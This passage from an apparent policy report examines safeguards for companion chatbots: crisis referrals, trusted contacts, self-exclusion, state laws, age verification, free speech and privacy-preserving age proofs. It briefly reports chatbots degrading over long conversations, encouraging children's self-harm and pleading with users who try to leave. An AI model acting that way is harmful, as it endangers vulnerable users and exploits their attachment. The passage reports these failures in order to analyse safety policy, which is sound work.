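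Whiteside also wants the chatbot to remind users each time that it is a machine, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that such reminders can hurt isolated people. Until someone tests the two approaches, an operator could offer users a person to talk to without dwelling on the fact that the chatbot is a machine.

When Gemini detects a possible crisis, it keeps its offer of help visible for the rest of the conversation, which makes the referral harder to miss (KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*). Claude may offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through suicidal moments, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*. A plan is useful to someone who will not call a stranger but might follow steps they wrote themselves.

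Most people seem to ignore break prompts. They are so little trouble that they are worth showing to adults anyway, but a prompt in the middle of a crisis could seem like a dismissal. ChatGPT should probably stop showing break prompts once it has offered a helpline.

### A contact chosen in advance

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend, relative or carer whom ChatGPT may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how this works:

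1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
3. Trained staff review the conversation, ideally within an hour.
4. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that suicide came up and encouraging them to check in. The message does not include any of the conversation.

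Trusted Contact avoids several problems with alerts to parents. An adult with a violent partner can choose a sister instead, and an adult with no one suitable can leave the feature off. Because the user agreed beforehand, a false alarm is more likely to cause an awkward phone call than a sense of betrayal. The warning in the second step also gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, which may be better than any automated message.

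The feature's main weakness is that users must set it up before a crisis. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had never told its reporter or several other users about the feature. It did not tell a colleague who opened a new account either, and when she asked, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that it had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this by adding one screen to the sign-up process.

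People who have already survived a crisis may be the most willing to choose a contact in advance. In focus groups held by Whiteside's organisation, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted a way to do this while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade others to sign up, because suicidal people often believe they are a burden. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her thoughts from everyone close to her, might have refused.

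Users can also remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. OpenAI could let people choose a delay of, say, two days before a removal takes effect. That would suit someone who knows they push friends away when they are ill, but it would be dangerous if the contact turned abusive. Users should therefore be able to skip the delay by naming a replacement.

The alerts cover only suicide. A man who believes ChatGPT has chosen him for a secret mission, or who has stopped seeing friends in order to talk to it, will not trigger one unless he also seems suicidal. Extending the feature to psychosis might help people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, who could name a contact while they are well. But psychosis is rarer and probably harder to recognise from text, so more of the alerts would be wrong.

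### Barring yourself

Gamblers can self-exclude by asking a casino or betting site to ban them for a fixed period. In *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had barred themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most gambled less and had fewer gambling problems than before. But half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded. The researchers attributed the benefit more to the act of enrolling than to enforcement.

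People who enrol have usually already decided to change, and the study had no comparison group, so the ban itself may explain little of the improvement. If enrolling does help, a chatbot operator could offer something similar cheaply. A user who regularly stays up until 3 a.m. talking to a companion chatbot could bar themselves at night or for a month, with no way to reverse it on impulse. This would be stronger than the limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many of which users could extend after a short wait.

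Someone who self-excludes from one chatbot could easily switch to another. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from every licensed gambling site at once, which is possible because those sites have to verify their customers' identities. Chatbot operators generally don't verify identities, and some let people chat without an account. A shared register of self-excluded users would require operators to identify everyone else too, which is a lot to demand for a voluntary tool. Self-exclusion from a single operator's chatbots is still worth offering, because someone attached to one companion may not want a substitute.

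The ban should never block access to a crisis line. Users should also be able to save their conversations before it takes effect, since some people grieve when they lose a companion chatbot.

### Human review and the police

Human reviewers can spot a novelist whom software has mistaken for someone in danger, but they can't read everything a broad detector flags. If each of the nine million weekly flags in the first example took five minutes to review, an operator would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. With the most selective detector, it would need about 1,400 but would miss half the people at risk. OpenAI describes its reviewers for Trusted Contact as a small team. A small team can manage partly because OpenAI reviews conversations for this purpose only when a user has named a contact.

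Review also means a stranger reads something the user may have told no one else. OpenAI limits this intrusion by warning the user beforehand, which is fair, but the warning could lead some people to stop talking just as they have begun to ask for help.

OpenAI does not send reviewers' findings about suicidal users to the police, and its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives privacy as the reason. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes police referrals only for threats to other people. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police as of February 2026. Altman has called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal minor whose parents can't be reached, but he was not talking about adults.

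This restraint seems right as a general rule. Crisis lines do sometimes call emergency services, but a trained person has usually spoken to the caller first and can ask where they are and what they intend to do. An operator's reviewer has only a transcript, perhaps an hour old. Saltz and Leibowicz also heard from people with lived experience that emergency intervention can go badly, particularly for minorities at higher risk of police violence. There may be exceptions. If a user gives an address and describes an attempt already under way, calling an ambulance would be easier to defend than doing nothing.

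### What the law requires for adults

The state laws require operators to respond when a user's words suggest a crisis, but not to find out which adults are vulnerable. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the duties under three of these laws. The duties in Oregon and Washington begin on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | California, SB 243 | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect risk | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts | Evidence-based methods, covering intent as well as thoughts | Reasonable methods, including for eating disorders |
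| First response | Refer the user to a crisis service | Give contact details and a link for 988, or a youth line for under-25s | Refer the user to crisis resources, through software or a person |
| If the user continues | Nothing specified | Further intervention based on clinical best practices | Nothing specified |
| Publish | Number of referrals, through a state office from July 2027 | Number of referrals each year | Number of referrals in the previous year |

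Oregon's duty to intervene further is the most demanding, but the law does not define it and leaves the operator to decide, using clinical expertise, what the chatbot does. Repeating the 988 number would probably not be enough. Ending the conversation might not be either, because clinicians generally favour keeping a suicidal person talking. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues in which one open model became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. An operator whose chatbot behaved this way might struggle to show that it was following best practice.

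Under a reasonable protocol, the chatbot might ask directly about immediate danger, offer to connect the user to a person, help with a safety plan and suggest contacting someone they trust. China's draft rules would have required operators to alert someone on an adult's behalf, but none of the three laws expressly does.

The published counts will show how many referrals operators make but not whether anyone acted on them. A high number could mean that many users are in crisis or that the detector is too sensitive. Operators could make the figures far more useful by also reporting how many people clicked through to a helpline.

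The laws do much less for adults who are dependent or psychotic but not suicidal. Some states extend their protocols to severe emotional crises. Otherwise, these adults mostly get notices that the chatbot is an AI, which someone with a delusion may not believe.

### Forced limits and the right to decide

The best argument for forcing adults to stop is that long conversations can become dangerous. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two months later, the company estimated that its latest models behaved reliably more than 95% of the time in a set of difficult long conversations, which means up to one in 20 responses might still fail. In 2026, Mpathic found that advice tended to get worse as conversations went on.

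An operator can protect at-risk adults without cutting them off. It can switch a sensitive conversation to a safer model, as OpenAI already does, or carry the important facts into a new chat. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful.

Limits on dependent adults are harder to justify, but supporters can fairly argue that dependence weakens the capacity to choose that autonomy is supposed to protect. Someone who means to stop at midnight but is still typing at four may not be doing what they want. Companies also design the product, so leaving users alone with it isn't neutral. A suicidal crisis often passes, which is a strong reason to interfere briefly with a choice that can't be undone.

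The case for autonomy is strongest for people with few alternatives. A woman whose illness keeps her at home might talk to a companion for six hours a day, knowing that it is software. It helps her fill long afternoons and practise conversations she finds difficult, and she can talk about her pain as often as she likes. A two-hour daily limit would take away four hours of something she values without giving her friends, transport or better care, and the studies used to justify it have not shown that longer use causes harm.

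A detector could easily mistake an isolated adult who spends hours with a chatbot for someone in trouble. OpenAI looks for attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Software can count a user's hours and detect that she rarely mentions other people, but it can't tell whether the chatbot replaced her friends or she started using it after they had stopped visiting. Disability advocates have long defended the "dignity of risk", the idea that protecting people from every risk also denies them an ordinary adult life. A rule that restricted adults because they seemed ill or lonely would impose that kind of protection on people who had not asked for it.

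Shortening sessions for users who admit to loneliness could also backfire. If users learn of the rule, they will stop admitting it, and the operator will lose information it needs in an emergency. Some students who used Replika credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts, which is a further reason not to remove a companion from someone who says it keeps them alive.

On present evidence, operators should interrupt an adult without permission only when there are signs of imminent danger, and only for long enough to offer human help. When the concern is dependence, they should offer limits and self-exclusion prominently and let the user decide. They can still restrict how the companion behaves, for example by stopping it from pleading with users who try to leave. Such a rule protects vulnerable adults without reducing their time with the companion, and the operator doesn't have to guess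 who is vulnerable.

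## What do age checks cost in privacy and free speech, and can that cost be avoided?

To keep minors away from a chatbot feature, an operator usually has to check adults too. Some adults will hand over identity documents that could leak, and others will give up the feature instead. US courts have accepted this burden on adults for pornography and are letting Texas impose it on app downloads for now, but no court seems to have ruled on a companion chatbot law. A cryptographic proof of age could remove most of the privacy risk. Making chatbots safer for everyone would make some checks unnecessary, but it can restrict adults more than a check would.

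### The tests that courts apply

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it protects people's right to receive speech as well as to speak. When someone challenges a law that burdens speech, the court first chooses how demanding to be. The Supreme Court of the United States' *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) sets out three tests:

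| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech because of its content | The law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law ignores content, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
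| Rational basis | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity | The law has some conceivable rational basis |

Suppose a state required proof of adulthood before a chatbot would role-play a romance, and opponents suggested parental controls instead. Under strict scrutiny, the state would lose unless it could show that parental controls would protect children less effectively. Under intermediate scrutiny, it could require age checks even if parental controls worked better. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes strict scrutiny as very difficult to satisfy, so both sides argue hard over which test applies.

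### What the Supreme Court decided about pornography

In 2004, the Supreme Court held that a federal law against showing minors sexual material online was probably unconstitutional, partly because filtering software would burden adults less. In June 2025, it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. The Court had moved to intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, so the law could stand even though filters might have worked as well or better.

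The majority reasoned that states may stop minors from seeing material that is obscene for minors, even though adults have a right to see it. In its view, that power includes the power to ask for proof of age, as shops do. It concluded that the burden on adults is incidental because they have no right to avoid the check.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the law impedes adults' access to protected speech because of the speech's content, which ordinarily requires strict scrutiny (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). She thought the law might well pass that test and objected mainly to the majority's use of a less demanding one.

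The ruling probably helps a state that wants age checks for sexual role play with a chatbot, but it gives much less support to rules about friendship or flattery. According to the Congressional Research Service, obscenity is the only kind of speech for which the Court has let legislatures set different limits for adults and minors. In 2011 the Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. It is not obscene for a chatbot to tell a lonely 15-year-old that it missed her, so a state would need another reason to forbid it.

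The Texas law is awkward to apply even to a chatbot's sexual content. It covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, but a chatbot writes something new for each user, so it has no fixed body of material to measure.

### How two courts judged the Texas app-store act

A Texas law requires app stores to verify new customers' ages and obtain a parent's consent for minors' downloads. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on 23 December 2025. On 4 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended the block because it thought the state would probably win. Both orders appear in *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), a Supreme Court filing.

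| Issue | Judge Pitman | Fifth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the act regulates | Access to almost every kind of speech in apps | Commercial transactions, in which users of "free" apps pay with their data |
| Test | Strict scrutiny, though the act would fail intermediate scrutiny too | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
| Exemptions for some emergency and admissions-test apps | They favour certain content | They probably depend on why people need the service, or on who provides it |
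| Fit with the state's aims | Far too broad | Reasonable |
| Terms such as "material change" | Too vague | Clear enough |

Pitman compared the act to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door and turn teenagers away unless a parent agreed. He noted that it covers dictionaries and weather apps, and that Texas had offered no evidence that these harm anyone. The state could instead have targeted apps it could show to be addictive. By that reasoning, a narrower law covering only companion chatbots would be easier to defend, but the state would still need evidence of harm, and the existing trials provide little.

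The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest when applied to app downloads. A child who installs an app accepts a contract that may let the company use the child's data and may waive the right to sue, and states have long regulated contracts with children. But the argument does little to justify rules about later conversations, such as the time limits in Adam's Law.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes every online age-check mandate, objects in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that schools, charities and religious groups give away apps that may collect no data. He also points out that the 2025 pornography ruling justified the easier test only for content that is obscene for minors. The Fifth Circuit avoided this problem by relying on the rules for commercial speech, so its conclusion depends on treating the download of a free news app as a sale.

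The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to restore the block. On 6 July Justice Samuel Alito refused in two one-sentence orders, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). He did not decide whether the act is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit had only predicted the outcome of the appeal, and one of its three judges agreed to suspend the block without joining the reasoning. Its view does not bind federal courts in California or New York.

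The temporary result may last even if the act is struck down. Apple and Google complied as soon as the Fifth Circuit acted, and Goldman puts the odds at zero that they would remove their age checks if the act fell. That is a guess, but companies that have paid to build a system and face similar laws elsewhere have reason to keep it.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

If a chatbot's output is not speech, a state can regulate it much like any other product. The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, reported that she also found the company could assert its users' right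 to receive that output.

Garcia argued that words are speech only if they reflect a human intention to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, she cited an old ruling about a talking cat named Blackie, in which the court saw no need for the owners to assert the cat's rights. Character Technologies' lawyers called the comparison misplaced.

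*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, criticises Conway's analysis as cursory. FIRE also filed a brief arguing that she had broken with a well-established First Amendment tradition. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes another advocate, Branum, who warns that without protection a government could dictate what chatbots tell people about gender or marriage.

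Branum's warning is persuasive because it does not depend on whether software can intend anything. A Columbia Journalism Review column, *Does AI have speech rights?*, presents the opposing view that language models string words together by probability, without intending to communicate. That is a good reason to deny the chatbot rights, but the people who read its answers still have rights. A government that blocked machine translations of foreign newspapers would clearly be restricting what people can read, even though no person writes each translated sentence.

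Some safety rules would still be constitutional if the First Amendment protected people who read chatbot output. States can already punish incitement and speech that is integral to a crime. A narrow rule against encouraging a child to attempt suicide might survive even strict scrutiny, though a ban on compliments would be much less likely to.

The parties settled, so higher courts never reviewed Conway's ruling. As of July 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review found no definitive guidance from any court. The next ruling could come from a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University. In that suit, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

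### Lawsuits that could affect chatbot laws

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court. NetChoice, the trade association that got Virginia's social media time limits blocked, brought two suits against New York in November, but neither concerns the state's chatbot laws. One challenges the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts algorithmic social media feeds for minors (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The other challenges mandatory warning labels, which NetChoice says would force websites to speak for the state (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*).

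In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about social media's effects on their health, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The ruling could affect the notices that chatbot laws require. A notice that the user is talking to an AI is legally safer, since courts are usually more willing to let states require plain, undisputed facts. A message suggesting that long conversations are unhealthy would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the evidence is weak.

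New York's S9051B is probably the chatbot law most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because it bars operators from offering minors a chatbot that flatters or gives personal opinions. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, points out that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. Under strict scrutiny, opponents could use that draft to argue that the legislature had a less restrictive option and abandoned it.

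The time limits in Adam's Law resemble Virginia's, but OpenAI supported Adam's Law, so a trade association or users may have to bring any challenge. Apple and Google likewise left it to others to sue over the Texas app-store act.

A court could also impose an age gate without a new statute. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). To obey such an order, OpenAI would have to determine which users are minors, so adults would face the same checks as under a statute.

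### What happens when identity documents leak

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a customer support contractor. Discord said the attackers might have obtained photographs of the government IDs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages.

The documents in the Discord breach came from appeals by people who disputed the result of their first age check. Most descriptions of age checks concentrate on that first step, such as a facial scan that software deletes within seconds, but a company can run a careful automated check and still accumulate passports in its support system.

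Even a check that asks very few adults for proof would collect a lot of data on a large service. In the earlier example of a million users, an age-prediction system wrongly flagged 45,000 adults, of whom 30,000 verified their age. On a service with a billion users, the same invented rates would produce 30 million verifications. How long the company keeps the images then matters a great deal:

- If it kept them all, a single breach could expose 30 million people.
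- If it deleted each one after seven days, and the checks were spread evenly over a year, a breach would expose about 575,000 at a time (30 million × 7 ÷ 365).

Persona, which checks ages for ChatGPT, keeps images for at most seven days. Deleting them that quickly would therefore cut the exposure by 98%, though an attacker who went unnoticed for months could still copy new images as they arrived.

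Identification is more sensitive on a chatbot because of what people tell it. Someone might discuss an affair, an illness or a violent husband on an account that doesn't carry her real name. Kagan warned in the pornography case that a website might sell information about its visitors, lose it to hackers or have to hand it over under subpoena. She expected some adults to stay away as a result, so the privacy risk would also harm free speech. Some adults might likewise give up companion chatbots rather than identify themselves, though there don't seem to be any figures on how many would.

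### Proving age without revealing identity

An operator needs to know only whether a user is old enough. Cryptography can prove this without revealing a name or a date of birth. A simple method uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse:

1. A bank that knows a customer is 30 gives her a secret random number. It also applies the hash function to that number 30 times and signs the result.
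2. To prove that she is at least 18, she applies the function to her secret number 12 times (30 − 18). She sends the operator her result and the signed one.
3. The operator applies the function to her result another 18 times. If this produces the signed number, she is at least 18.

The operator can't tell how many times she applied the function, so it doesn't learn that she is 30. A 15-year-old's signed number would come from applying the function only 15 times. To pass as 18, he would have to run the function backwards three times, which he can't do.

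With this method, the customer shows the same signed number everywhere, so two operators could still compare records and discover that they have the same user. The bank could prevent this by issuing her many single-use credentials. A more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets her prove that she holds a valid credential without showing it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a design for an app that would let people prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else.

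A good system of this kind would have made the Discord breach far less serious, because the contractor would have held proofs of age instead of passports. But several problems would remain.

Someone still has to establish the user's age first. Relying on a bank or passport office that already has this information creates few new records, but it excludes people without an account or a document, as ordinary document checks do.

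Anonymity also makes cheating harder to detect. If an operator can't tell one adult's proof of age from another's, every child in a school could use the same borrowed credential. The issuer could tie each credential to one phone or limit how often it can be used, but an adult could still unlock the phone and hand it to a child.

The proof lets the user avoid giving the operator a passport, but it doesn't make the rest of the account anonymous. The operator may still have the user's email address, payment details and months of conversations.

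Anonymous proofs could also affect the constitutional cases. They burden adults less, so a state could more easily defend a law that accepts them. They also make it harder to defend a law that insists on a passport photograph under strict scrutiny, because they are a less restrictive way to check age. New York is in a fairly good position, since its law already requires operators to offer at least one less intrusive method.

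### Making chatbots safer for everyone

An operator that gives every user the protections meant for children does not need to know anyone's age. This would also protect the minors whom age checks miss, and at-risk adults whom no age check could find. What adults lose depends on the rule:

| Rule for every user | What adults lose |
|---|---|
| Crisis referrals | Almost nothing |
| No pleading when a user says goodbye | Almost nothing |
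| No memory of earlier conversations | Help with long projects; a companion that knows them |
| No simulated romance | The main reason some adults use a companion |
| Two-hour daily limit | A work tool for much of the day |

The first two rules hardly need an age check. Operators should apply them to everyone, which also avoids the errors that come with any check. The last three would place a real burden on adults.

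If a state made such rules compulsory for everyone, they could be harder to defend under the Constitution than age checks. The Supreme Court has long held that a state may not keep adults from sexual material merely because it is unsuitable for children. A universal ban on sexual role play would therefore probably fail, whereas a law that let adults through after an age check might survive. A federal judge blocked an Arkansas law banning social media features that companies know can cause harm, because it prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). Companies can adopt the same designs voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

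A compromise is to start everyone on the safer version and let adults unlock some features with an anonymous proof of age. In the example of a million users, 900,000 are adults. If 10% of them wanted romantic role play, 90,000 would have to prove their age, twice as many as the 45,000 whom the age-prediction system wrongly flagged. But those 90,000 would have chosen the check, and the operator would not need to study everyone's behaviour for signs of youth. A minor who did nothing would stay in the safer version, whereas the prediction system misclassified 10,000 minors as adults.

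This works less well for features that most adults want. If 80% of adults wanted a chatbot that remembers them, 720,000 would need to prove their age, and the safer version would spare only the other 20% from an age check. Lawmakers should therefore keep the list of adult-only features short.

### The case for a child flag and the case for age checks

Ambrose, of the think tank ITIF, wants parents to be able to switch on a "child flag" when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if the flag is on. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot operators would collect no extra personal information. Parents would need to enter the child's age only once per device.

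The flag would restrict adults' privacy and free speech less than any other proposal, but it protects only children whose parents switch it on. Teenagers who buy a second-hand phone, or whose parents have never heard of the flag, would appear to be adults. Since few families seem to use supervision tools they have to set up themselves, the children most in need of protection might well go without it. Asking for an age whenever someone sets up a device, as California will, should reach more families with little further effect on adults.

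Civil-liberties advocates stress that minors, like adults, have rights. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, the student group challenging the Texas act, also argues that the state should not tell parents how to supervise their children, according to ABC News. Some parents would let a 16-year-old choose her own apps, but in Texas they must approve each download separately.

Texas replies that without the act, a child can agree to give away personal data and see almost anything without a parent knowing. Parents can't supervise an account they don't know about. Supporters of age checks can also point out that adults routinely show identification to buy alcohol. The comparison is weaker online because a shop assistant glances at a card and hands it back, while a website may keep a copy. An anonymous proof of age would make the online check much more like the one in the shop.

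Child-safety groups argue that the present system fails children. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute told the courts that thousands of children had been sexually extorted, contacted by traffickers or encouraged by chatbots to harm themselves, often in apps that stores presented as safe for young teenagers. Two technology scholars, Meg Leta Jones and Joel Thayer, cited suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Pitman called such consequences substantial, but noted that Texas itself had not used these arguments to justify the act.

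These cases are a good reason to act, but they don't show that checking everyone's age would have prevented the harm. If an app store rates a dangerous app as suitable for 13-year-olds, many parents will approve it. The state could penalise the false rating or require the operator to fix the chatbot without making adults show identification. Child-safety groups have a stronger case for age checks on features that are acceptable for adults but not for children, such as sexual role play, because removing those features to protect children would also take them away from adults.
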